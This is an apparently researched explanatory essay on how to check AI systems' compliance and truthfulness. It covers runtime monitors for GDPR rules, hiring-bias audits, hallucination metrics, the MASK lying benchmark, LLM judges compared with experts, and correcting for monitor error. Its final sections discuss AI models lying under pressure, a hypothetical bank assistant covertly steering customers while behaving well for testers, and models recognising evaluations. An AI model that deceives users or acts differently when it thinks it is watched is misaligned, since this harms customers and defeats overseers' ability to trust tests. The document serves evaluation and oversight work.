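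Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed three verdicts for monitors that watch a system while it runs, and Alamdari and colleagues adopt them. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if no continuation could break it, and "open" otherwise. The verdict on the consent rule can change from open to violated at any event, but it will normally never reach "satisfied" while the assistant keeps running, because the next email could break the rule even after ten million events without a breach. The bank can answer a narrower question, such as whether the assistant broke the rule before 30 June, if its log up to that date is complete and correct.

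Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) prove in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that no monitor can recognise every breach and every case of compliance, except for trivial rules that every possible run satisfies or every possible run breaks. Their proof assumes that a run may stop at any point, even before anything has happened, and that a monitor cannot take back a verdict. If the empty run complies with the rule, a monitor that recognised every case would have to declare compliance at once, and would therefore accept every run, whatever happened next. If the empty run breaks the rule, the monitor would have to reject every run for the same reason.

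Researchers have therefore adopted weaker requirements. Pnueli and Zaks called a rule monitorable if some further events could still lead to a definite verdict. Aceto and colleagues point out that this can be read as requiring a verdict to be possible at the start of a run, or at every point however the run develops. For example, a monitor is always worth running for the rule that an agent must never fail and must eventually succeed, because a failure at any time would show that the agent had broken the rule. A success would not establish compliance, because a failure could follow.

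For some rules, no monitor can ever reach a verdict. One example from Aceto and colleagues is a rule that a certain event happens only a finite number of times. A bank would be committing to such a rule if it promised a regulator that its assistant would eventually stop misquoting fees for good. However long the record, the latest wrong quote could be the last or another could follow, so a monitor could never confirm that the bank had kept or broken its promise. A regulator that wants a commitment it can check should ask for a date by which the misquoting will stop.

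### How well programs and models apply such rules

Kahani and colleagues tested their monitor on four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline agent, a medical-records agent and a bank agent that checks the identity of new customers. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers set the agents to carry out requests without refusing, so that any protection would come from the monitor. The monitor enforced four GDPR principles: consent, using data only for declared purposes, using no more data than those purposes required, and disclosing nothing about a person who had asked for their data to be erased. Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to cause a breach and 100 harmless ones.

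Without a monitor, every attempt to make the shopping and bank agents use data without consent succeeded. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal data, stopped almost none of these attempts because it examines each message on its own. The new monitor blocked every breach of the four principles and raised no false alarms on the harmless dialogues. The checks took a few millionths of a second per event, fast enough to block an action before it happens.

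These perfect scores mainly show that the researchers programmed the rules correctly, because the test for whether an attack had succeeded used the same trace and written policy as the monitor. The monitor also received an exact list of the personal data in each event. In practice, software has to extract that list from ordinary language. To simulate the software's mistakes, the researchers randomly hid labels from the monitor. The table gives the range across the four agents.

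| Labels deleted | Consent breaches missed | Excess-data breaches missed | Erasure breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5–10% | 2–3% | 0–12% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 8–24% | 12–33% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 20–45% | 16–60% |

When the researchers added false labels at a rate of 10%, the monitor raised false alarms on up to 16% of the harmless traffic. The monitor missed no breaches of the purpose rule at any level of deletion, but only because the deletions left the purpose labels untouched. Random deletions are probably a mild test. A real extractor may miss the same phrase every time, or do badly in one language, and then the missed breaches would all affect the same customers.

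To check their interpretation of the law separately, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the text of the relevant GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 breaches from the unmonitored runs, without showing it their formulas. It agreed that a breach had occurred in 100% of the erasure cases, 99% of the excess-data cases and 91% of the purpose cases, but only 71% of the consent cases. Kahani and colleagues attribute the lower consent figure to real ambiguity about when a new use of a support channel requires consent. The formula can't resolve that ambiguity, because needs_consent(p) is one of its inputs.

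Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of finding rule breaches in a log. The simpler way is to give a language model the whole log and the rules in plain English, and ask it to find the breaches. In the other, a language model only labels what happens at each step, and a conventional program then applies the rules, written in a formal language for statements about time. The researchers used logs of AI agents delivering packages, cooking and doing a science experiment in text-based simulations. One cooking rule required an agent that picks up a knife to cut something within the next four steps.

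Over 40 runs per method, the divided approach had the highest F1 scores, which reflect both missed breaches and false alarms. Small models used as labellers did better than the largest models used as judges. The comparison favours the program somewhat, because the researchers defined the right answers as the program's own verdicts when given perfect labels. But giving some of the judges those same labels did not reliably improve their results, which suggests that the judges had trouble reasoning about the order of events as well as recognising them. The labelling models labelled about 98% of statements correctly in the science simulation but only 77% to 79% in the delivery simulation.

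A second experiment tested only whether models could track the order of events. The researchers generated lists of random events, such as a red oval appearing beside a deer, and asked models whether one event was followed at some point by another. Half the lists met the condition, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Smaller models began to lose accuracy when about ten steps separated the two events, and over longer gaps they did almost no better than guessing. The strongest models handled this simple condition well at gaps of up to 1,000 steps but were less accurate on a complex one with 16 alternative sequences. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from one to 20 and as each step contained more detail. Stating the rule more precisely did not reliably improve accuracy.

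The models in the study included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well over a year old, and they worked without tools. A current model that could write a short program to search the log would probably do better, and it would divide the work in much the same way. At the bank, a customer might consent in January and receive an email in November, with thousands of events in between, and a database query could still find the January record.

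### Equal treatment needs many people's records

Suppose the bank also uses an automated tool to choose which job applicants to interview. A rejected applicant's trace shows the decision but not how the tool treated anyone else. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty in 2008 for requirements on a set of traces rather than on each trace separately. A rule that applicants who differ only in sex must receive the same decision is a hyperproperty, and two traces are enough to show a breach. Such pairs are rare among real applicants, but a tester can create them by submitting the same application twice and changing only the applicant's sex.

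Discrimination law can also compare rates between groups, which requires many records. It also requires knowing each applicant's group, which an employer may not have recorded. A common first check is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often:

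impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

If the tool invites 200 of 400 men and 110 of 300 women, the selection rates are 50% and 36.7%. The impact ratio for women is 0.367 ÷ 0.5, or 0.73. Because this is below 0.8, it would generally count as evidence of adverse impact under the guidelines.

That does not yet amount to a legal finding. With a tenth as many applicants, the bank might invite 20 of 40 men and 11 of 30 women. The ratio would again be 0.73, but one more invitation to a woman would raise it to exactly 0.8. If the tool gave men and women equal chances, a gap this large in either direction would still appear in more than a quarter of samples this size, but in fewer than one in 1,000 samples the size of the full one.

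Even in the full sample, combining different jobs can create a disparity that exists in none of them. The same totals could arise like this:

| | Men invited | Women invited |
|---|---|---|
| Branch jobs | 180 of 300 (60%) | 75 of 125 (60%) |
| Head-office jobs | 20 of 100 (20%) | 35 of 175 (20%) |
| All jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 110 of 300 (36.7%) |

Within each kind of job, men and women are equally likely to be invited. The overall gap arises because more of the women applied for the jobs that are harder to get. The log does not show whether the combined or the separate figures are the right comparison, so someone has to decide.

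If a disparity remains, a Title VII claimant must normally link it to a particular employment practice. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less discrimination. Evidence on these points comes from job descriptions, validation studies and witnesses. An employer can still be liable when the ratio is above 0.8, since the tool could have rejected an individual woman because of her sex.

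### Open standards and paperwork

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. A program could check whether a system reaches 99% accuracy, but someone must first decide that 99% is appropriate for how the system is used. Phrases such as "reasonable" and "without undue delay" raise the same difficulty. Courts, regulators and technical standards can narrow their meaning, but a new law may have little such guidance.

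In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured how far people with legal training agree about compliance with the AI Act. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as tools for credit scoring and hiring, and steered two thirds of the excerpts towards a breach. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles, which cover risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Three raters from a team of six law students, graduates and qualified lawyers scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high).

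The raters' agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers call this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. Two raters with opposite leanings caused much of the disagreement, and excluding them raises the figure to 0.786. On average, the raters disagreed most about the articles on data and on accuracy and security. The widest split was over risk management for a credit-scoring system, which one rater scored 1 and the other two scored 5.

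Ten language models then rated the same excerpts. Their agreement with the median human rating ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. This does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more reliable than the people, because the median of three ratings is steadier than any one person's and the researchers used a different statistic for agreement among the human raters. o3-mini rated compliance higher than the human median on 54.2% of the excerpts and lower on only 1.7%, so a regulator who relied on it would tend to miss breaches.

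AIReg-Bench tests the reading of documents, which are the right evidence for some duties. Kahani and colleagues exclude impact assessments, records of processing and data breach reporting from their monitor's scope because these are tasks for the organisation rather than the agent. The trace of a bank's agent might show a leak of customer data, but whether the bank told the regulator on time depends on when its staff became aware of the leak and what they sent.

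Documents can describe safeguards that nobody uses. The systems in AIReg-Bench are fictional, so the raters had no behaviour to compare with the descriptions. For a real system, a document might describe an employee reviewing every rejected loan application, while the log shows that the employee approved each rejection within two seconds. An investigator would need both to find the problem.

### New York's hiring law, seen from outside

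New York City's Local Law 144 combines a test of equal treatment with duties to publish and notify. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city unless they ensure that a bias audit was done and give the required notices. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The audits report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with Local Law 144, although that ratio might prompt a claim under other laws.

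Outsiders cannot always tell whether an employer has complied with a law that requires it to publish documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13, but the researchers could not conclude that the others had broken the law. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and employers have substantial discretion in judging whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may have no tool that the law covers, or it may be breaking the law, and a job applicant cannot tell which from its website.

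The city's enforcement agency had similar difficulty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work. A summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reports that the agency had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post bias audits. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

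Complaints are a weak substitute for disclosure under this law, because applicants often do not know that software has screened them. The auditors' 17 cases are only potential violations. To confirm one, an investigator would have to learn from the employer which tool it used and how much weight it gave the tool in its decisions.

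## Judging whether answers are true, and why experts are needed

A reviewer can check a quoted overdraft fee against the bank's fee table. To check an answer about tax on an inheritance, the reviewer may need a tax specialist, and two specialists may disagree.

### Truth and honesty

A false answer is not always a dishonest one. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, define three properties:

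- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A system that has no beliefs and never states anything meets all three definitions, so a developer must also aim for useful answers.

Suppose the bank's overdraft fee is €12, but the assistant looks it up in last year's table and tells a customer that it is €10. The assistant has reported what it found. If it had found the right fee but quoted €10 to keep the customer from leaving, it could have sent the same message. A reviewer with the current fee table can see that the message is false in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the reviewer needs evidence of what the assistant took the fee to be, such as a log of the table it read.

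Evans and colleagues recommend that regulators or industry bodies set standards for truthfulness rather than honesty alone. Checking honesty requires identifying a system's beliefs, and a developer could build a system too opaque for that. Training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood could also lead a system to believe the falsehood. And when many components produce an answer together, it may be that no single component said something it did not believe.

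Because nobody can avoid every error, the proposed standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. What is feasible depends on the information the system had and on what AI systems of the time can do. If the bank gave the assistant an old, undated fee table, the assistant's wrong quote may not be negligent, and the failure lies with the bank.

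### An attempt to measure lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 test cases is built around a factual claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to draft a press statement for someone who would benefit from the falsehood. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times neutrally, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims.

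If the neutral answers agree with one another, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. They score accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the known answer, so a model that is consistently wrong about the poverty rate is inaccurate but can still be honest.

In the published comparison of ten models, the share of cases in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models are old and the test cases deliberately put pressure on them, so these percentages are not estimates of how often current assistants lie to ordinary users.

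The measurement also assumes that a model's answers to neutral questions show what it believes, so a model that gave the same deliberate falsehood there and under pressure would count as honest. The researchers built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it, so a critic could argue that some models were only following instructions to write persuasive text. A language model extracted the claim from each answer. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts on lying matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

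### Consistency, confidence and citations

Companies often look for signs of truth that they can check automatically, such as consistency. If the assistant gives two different figures for the same fee on the same day, at least one is wrong. But if it reads the outdated table every time, it will repeat the same wrong figure, and asking again will not expose the error. MASK uses consistency as evidence of what a model believes and needs a separate answer key to decide whether the belief is true.

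An assistant's stated confidence is useful if it is well calibrated, which means that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. An evaluator can establish this only by checking a set of such answers against the truth. Even when the assistant is well calibrated, about one in ten of these answers is wrong, and the evaluator can't tell which from the confidence score. An assistant that is well calibrated on questions about fees may also be poorly calibrated on questions about tax.

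To check a citation fully, a reviewer must confirm that the source exists, supports the statement, and is correct and current. The BBC and European Broadcasting Union's toolkit on AI and news lists separate kinds of failure, including invented sources or links, inaccurate attribution, and wrong claims about whether a source is available. A program can find a dead link, but deciding whether a page supports a statement takes reading, and deciding whether the page is right may take expertise.

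A checklist can miss false statements too. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes its version of a legal benchmark in which three automated judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. The current version also checks the work against the source documents, and now gives no credit to work that contains a material invented fact, even if it meets every criterion.

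### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Evaluators can measure false statements directly when they know the correct answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has one short answer. The models have no search or other tools, and they are told to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

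Another language model then compares each reply with the reference answer. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu (British thermal units) per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

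This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which does not mean that 59% of its answers were false.

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly equals its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not get right. The table combines October results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with the firm's later results for Claude Fable 5.2. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, using the test's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

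| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. The two measures differ more sharply for an older model, Claude 4.5 Haiku. Its hallucination rate on the original version of the test was only 26%, which Jackson and colleagues count as low. But it answered just 16% of the questions correctly, so it gave more wrong answers (about 22%) than right ones.

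A customer who has received an answer cares about another number, the share of given answers that are wrong. From the same figures, that share is at most about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 13% for Claude Fable 5.2. But Gemini 4 Carbon leaves far more questions without a correct answer. A bank might still prefer it if it can pass those questions to its staff.

Figures from different tests may not be comparable even if they share a name. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for the model first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, within hours, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. To use any of these figures, a reader needs to know which questions the evaluator asked, whether the model could search, and what the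 rate is a percentage of.

The answer key can also contain mistakes. When Artificial Analysis updated the test in October 2026, it revised questions it had found ambiguous or erroneous. Because the models worked without tools, the results are weak evidence of how accurate an assistant would be if it looked up every fee before quoting it.

### In live use there is no answer key

Nobody writes reference answers for the questions that the bank's customers ask. A program can still check some replies, such as quoted fees, against existing records. But if a customer asks whether repaying a loan early would trigger a charge, someone must read the loan contract and work out which clause applies. The answer to a question about inheritance tax may depend on where the dead relative lived, which the customer may not have mentioned.

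An answer can also mislead without containing a false statement. The assistant might correctly say that a loan has no monthly fee but leave out the setup fee. MASK excludes such omissions. Evans and colleagues also exclude them from their definition of truthfulness, which they kept narrow because a narrow definition is easier to enforce. Some benchmarks do test for completeness. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on a benchmark of questions about software because it more often left out key facts. Graders can find an omission only if they know what the answer should have included.

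Refusals have the same problem. In a benchmark, the evaluator knows that the question has an answer. But if the bank's assistant says it doesn't know, a reviewer must find out whether the information was available before deciding whether the reply was prudent or unhelpful.

Customer complaints identify some wrong answers, but the errors customers notice are not typical. A customer is more likely to notice a wrong account balance than a wrong statement about tax law. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that adapts to each user could mislead the people who know least about a topic while telling the truth to those who would notice a falsehood. In that case, the users harmed most would be the least likely to complain.

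To judge most difficult answers, the bank must therefore ask either people with the relevant knowledge, who are expensive, or another language model, which is cheap but may not have that knowledge.

### Automated judges compared with experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski et al., 2024) compared language models with human experts as judges of AI answers in dietetics and mental health. Both chose the better answer from each pair. The model judges agreed with the experts on overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Choosing at random would produce agreement about half the time, so the model judges achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. The study covers two fields, and its models are now two years old.

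OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives the automated judge more guidance. For its 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote criteria for grading the replies, such as whether a reply tells the user to seek emergency care. A language model then decides whether each reply meets each criterion. To test the model's grading, the researchers compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. In five of seven themes, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did.

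This result does not show that the model can replace the physicians, because they had already decided what a good reply should contain. Checking whether a reply recommends an ambulance takes less medical knowledge than deciding whether the symptoms call for one. The AA-Omniscience grader has an even easier task, since it only compares a short reply with a reference answer.

Judges do much worse when experts have not written down what to look for. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that a human would match them 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval for the model's score is about 50% to 70%, so the score is clearly below the human estimate but hard to distinguish from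 guessing.

Newer models have not closed this gap. Sarah Wang reran the test on three of them in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, with 41 of 92 pairs right. Random guessing would score that low or lower about one time in six, so the result could easily be bad luck. But there is no sign that better general performance had made these models better judges of research. That same month, GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual knowledge on AA-Omniscience.

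These studies use different tasks and different measures of agreement, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Together, they suggest that an automated judge is most reliable when experts have already supplied the answer or the criteria. For the bank, that means paying a tax specialist to write down what a correct answer about inheritance must contain, and testing the judge on that subject before relying on it.

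Some organisations have relied entirely on people to judge answers. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a broadcasting trade body's summary, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

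People often remember the 45% figure, but it is the share of answers with significant issues, not the share that were false. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. An answer can be true and badly sourced, so a bank reading such a study should look for the accuracy figure. The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome, because assistants that answer news questions compete with them for an audience. Still, their journalists were well placed to recognise an outdated story or a misquoted report that a general-purpose judge might have missed.

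### When experts disagree

Experts do not always agree on the correct answer. Elmore and colleagues (2015) sent breast biopsy slides to 115 US pathologists and compared their diagnoses with those of an expert panel. The pathologists matched the panel 75% of the time overall and 96% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 48% of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. The legal raters in AIReg-Bench, described earlier, also agreed only moderately about compliance with the AI Act.

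Agreement between experts does not measure how often they are right. If two reviewers are each correct on 90% of cases and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of cases, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they learned the same mistaken rule in training, they will agree more often and be wrong together more often. The same applies to two language models with similar training data.

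The bank's response to a disagreement should depend on its cause. Two tax specialists may disagree because the customer never said where the relative lived. In that case neither verdict is reliable, and the better answer would have been to ask. They may be applying different standards, with one marking an answer wrong for leaving out a rare exception. The bank can settle that by writing a rule. One may have made an error, which a third reviewer can catch. Or the law may be unsettled, in which case an answer that presented either view as certain was a mistake.

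Taking a majority vote in every case would hide these differences. The bank could instead report a range. Suppose two specialists review 200 answers. They agree that six are wrong and disagree about another ten. The error rate is 3% if the bank counts only the agreed errors and 8% if it also counts the disputed ones. The disagreement doesn't affect the decision if the bank's limit is 10%, but if the limit is 5%, the bank has to resolve the disputed cases before it can claim to have met it.

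Evans and colleagues worry about giving any body the power to settle such disputes for all AI systems. Political interests could capture the body, or its past rulings could entrench a mistaken view. They suggest that rules should target egregious falsehoods, that systems should remain free to propose alternative views, and that adjudicators should not treat precedent as strongly binding. A rule limited to egregious falsehoods leaves many borderline answers unjudged, which is a drawback for a bank that wants to know its total error rate.

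### Correcting for a monitor's mistakes

Even where experts agree, they can read only a small share of the answers. An automated monitor has to read the rest, and the bank must allow for the monitor's mistakes. If r is the true share of wrong answers, the monitor's flags come from two sources:

flag rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

The first term covers wrong answers that the monitor catches, and the second covers acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction introduced earlier.

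Suppose the monitor flags 6% of the bank's answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The true rate is then (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or about 3.9%. For 100,000 answers, the numbers are as follows.

| | Wrong | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,117 | 2,883 | 6,000 |
| Not flagged | 779 | 93,221 | 94,000 |
| Total | 3,896 | 96,104 | 100,000 |

Only about half of the flags are correct, and that share falls as the assistant gets better. If the engineers fix most of the faults and the true error rate falls to 0.5%, the same monitor will flag about 3,385 answers, of which only 400, or 12%, will be wrong. Wrong answers will have fallen by 87%, but flags by only 44%. After this improvement, staff who spend their days dismissing false alarms may conclude that the monitor is useless.

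When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. With 6% of answers flagged and sensitivity still at 80%, the true rate would be 5.1% if specificity were 98%, and 2.6% if it were 96%. At 94%, false alarms would account for all the flags, and the estimate would be zero. Sensitivity matters less. With specificity at 97%, the true rate would be 4.5% if sensitivity were 70%, and 3.4% if it were 90%. A bank that reports a corrected rate should therefore also report how precisely it knows its monitor's specificity.

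### Why experts must also read unflagged answers

The bank can estimate both numbers from a sample that experts label. Suppose they review 200 of the 6,000 flagged answers and find that 104 are wrong, which is 52%. If they stopped there, they could estimate how many flags were false alarms but not how many errors the monitor missed, so its sensitivity could be nearly 100% or below 50%.

So they also review 1,000 answers drawn at random from the 94,000 the monitor did not flag, and find eight wrong. Scaling up these samples gives an estimated 3,120 wrong answers among the flagged ones and 752 among the rest. Sensitivity is 3,120 ÷ 3,872, or about 81%. The same calculation for acceptable answers gives a specificity of 97%.

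Without this scaling, the bank would overestimate the monitor's sensitivity, because the experts reviewed one in 30 of the flagged answers but only one in 94 of the others. The 1,200 reviewed answers include 112 wrong ones, of which the monitor flagged 104, so pooling them would give a sensitivity of 93%.

For that month, the samples also give the error rate directly, as 3,872 wrong answers in 100,000, or 3.9%. The correction formula becomes useful in later months, when the bank has new flags but no new labels. To use it, the bank has to assume that sensitivity and specificity have not changed. If customers start asking about a new product that the monitor handles badly, its sensitivity will fall, and the bank will not see this in the number of flags. The bank needs a fresh sample of unflagged answers from time to time, preferably a separate one for each important subject.

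The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight errors. The 95% interval for the error rate among unflagged answers runs from about 0.35% to 1.6%, or roughly 320 to 1,480 missed errors. The monitor's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 68% to 91%, and accounting for uncertainty in the flagged sample would widen that range.

The experts' own mistakes matter most here. If they wrongly reject 1% of acceptable answers, they will report about ten false errors in the unflagged sample, more than the eight errors they actually found. A second expert should therefore check every answer the first marks as wrong and some of those marked as acceptable. Neither expert should see the monitor's verdict beforehand, because it could influence their own.

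Missed errors also make a record with no observed errors weaker evidence. If checking catches only 80% of errors, the rule-of-three upper bound on the error rate rises by a quarter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the more general point, in a note added after the model's release, that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it together with the limitations of monitoring.

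With a specificity of 97%, the bank's monitor should wrongly flag about 30 of every 1,000 acceptable answers. If it flags none of 1,000 answers, the bank's engineers should check whether it is still running.

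## What experiments show about hidden aims and behaviour under test

An expert can find the mistake in a wrong answer, but an assistant with a hidden aim may not make any mistakes that reviewers can see. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its assistant covertly steers customers towards products that profit the software company. Reviewers pose as customers in 1,000 conversations, and every recommendation they receive is sound. The assistant may have no such aim, or it may steer real customers and give sound advice to anyone who seems to be a tester.

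### Why the record cannot decide

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the record if the assistant has the hidden aim, divided by the probability of the same record if it does not. An assistant that conceals the aim perfectly under test behaves exactly as one without the aim would. The two probabilities are then equal, so the ratio is 1 and the record does not change the odds that the assistant has the aim. Another 1,000 conversations of the same kind would not change them either.

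Nobody knows in advance that a model would conceal an aim so well. Suppose that, among assistants with the aim, a share q never reveal it under test, while the others reveal it with probability s in each conversation, independently. After n clean conversations the ratio is

q + (1 − q)(1 − s)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the ratio never falls below q. A reviewer who begins with a 10% suspicion and sets q at 50% can't get below about 5.3%, however long the test. A colleague with the same initial suspicion who sets q at 1% can get down to about 0.1%. More clean conversations can't resolve their disagreement about how well such a model could conceal its aim.

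The argument applies only to claims that a hidden aim is absent. A single conversation in which the assistant recommends the worse loan shows that it can give bad advice, and a consistent pattern would be evidence of steering. The argument also doesn't apply once the assistant stops concealing its aim. If it steers real customers and the bank logs their conversations, the steering is in the log, although finding it may mean comparing thousands of recommendations with what each customer needed. If the assistant would act on an aim only when given an opportunity that has not yet arisen, there would be no trace of that aim in the tests or the log.

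### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu put this argument to regulators in their May 2026 position paper. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the test results do not support what the developer asserts. A developer's claim that its model has no hidden objectives is fragile if the only evidence is red-teaming results, though the claim may still be true.

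Seth and Sankarapu accept behaviour as sufficient evidence for bounds on a model's robustness to specified inputs, as well as for the claims about bias and capabilities mentioned earlier. They consider evidence from the model's internals necessary to show that it has no hidden objectives and is not deceptive. They also hold that interpretability, the study of those internals, is not yet mature enough to provide that evidence on its own. On their account, nobody can currently verify that a leading model is free of hidden objectives or deception.

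Behaviour can show that a model has a capability, such as writing a working cyberattack, but not that it lacks one, because a model that fails may be holding back. The paper therefore counts "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that behaviour cannot establish.

Seth and Sankarapu name three results that would make them revise their view if they appeared within two or three years:

- Evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without examining internals.
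- Trials show that internal evidence separates well-behaved models from skilled deceivers no better than good behavioural tests do.
- Oversight bodies routinely accept evidence about a developer's processes as sufficient proof that a catastrophic risk is absent.

The first result would be hard to recognise because evaluators cannot count the hidden objectives they miss unless someone planted those objectives for them to find. The third result would show that regulators had accepted the evidence, not that the evidence was good.

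The authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Both work for Lexsi Labs, which Sankarapu founded. Lexsi belongs to the technology company Aurionpro, according to JM Financial Services' *Lexsi Labs by Aurionpro launches Orion-MSP and TabTune* (2025). IBS Intelligence, a financial technology publication, reports that Lexsi supplies Aurionpro's AI platform with interpretability and auditing tools. The authors are asking regulators to give more weight to a kind of evidence that their employer helps to produce. Readers can check the argument's logic for themselves, but this interest is a reason to examine the proposed remedy closely.

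### Whether models can tell a test from real use

A model can confine its good behaviour to tests only if it can recognise them. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for this recognition and any change in behaviour that follows. One way to measure the recognition is to show a model transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and ask it which are which. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

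Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 500 such conversations to 37 open models. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so these scores probably understate what leading models can do.

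Many of the models were recognising the format of a test rather than its purpose. A further experiment included genuine requests that looked like benchmark questions and test questions that looked like casual chat. The best score across its 5,733 prompts was 0.622. Google's Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 0.676 on the conversations, fell to 0.508. It treated nearly every prompt in benchmark format as a test.

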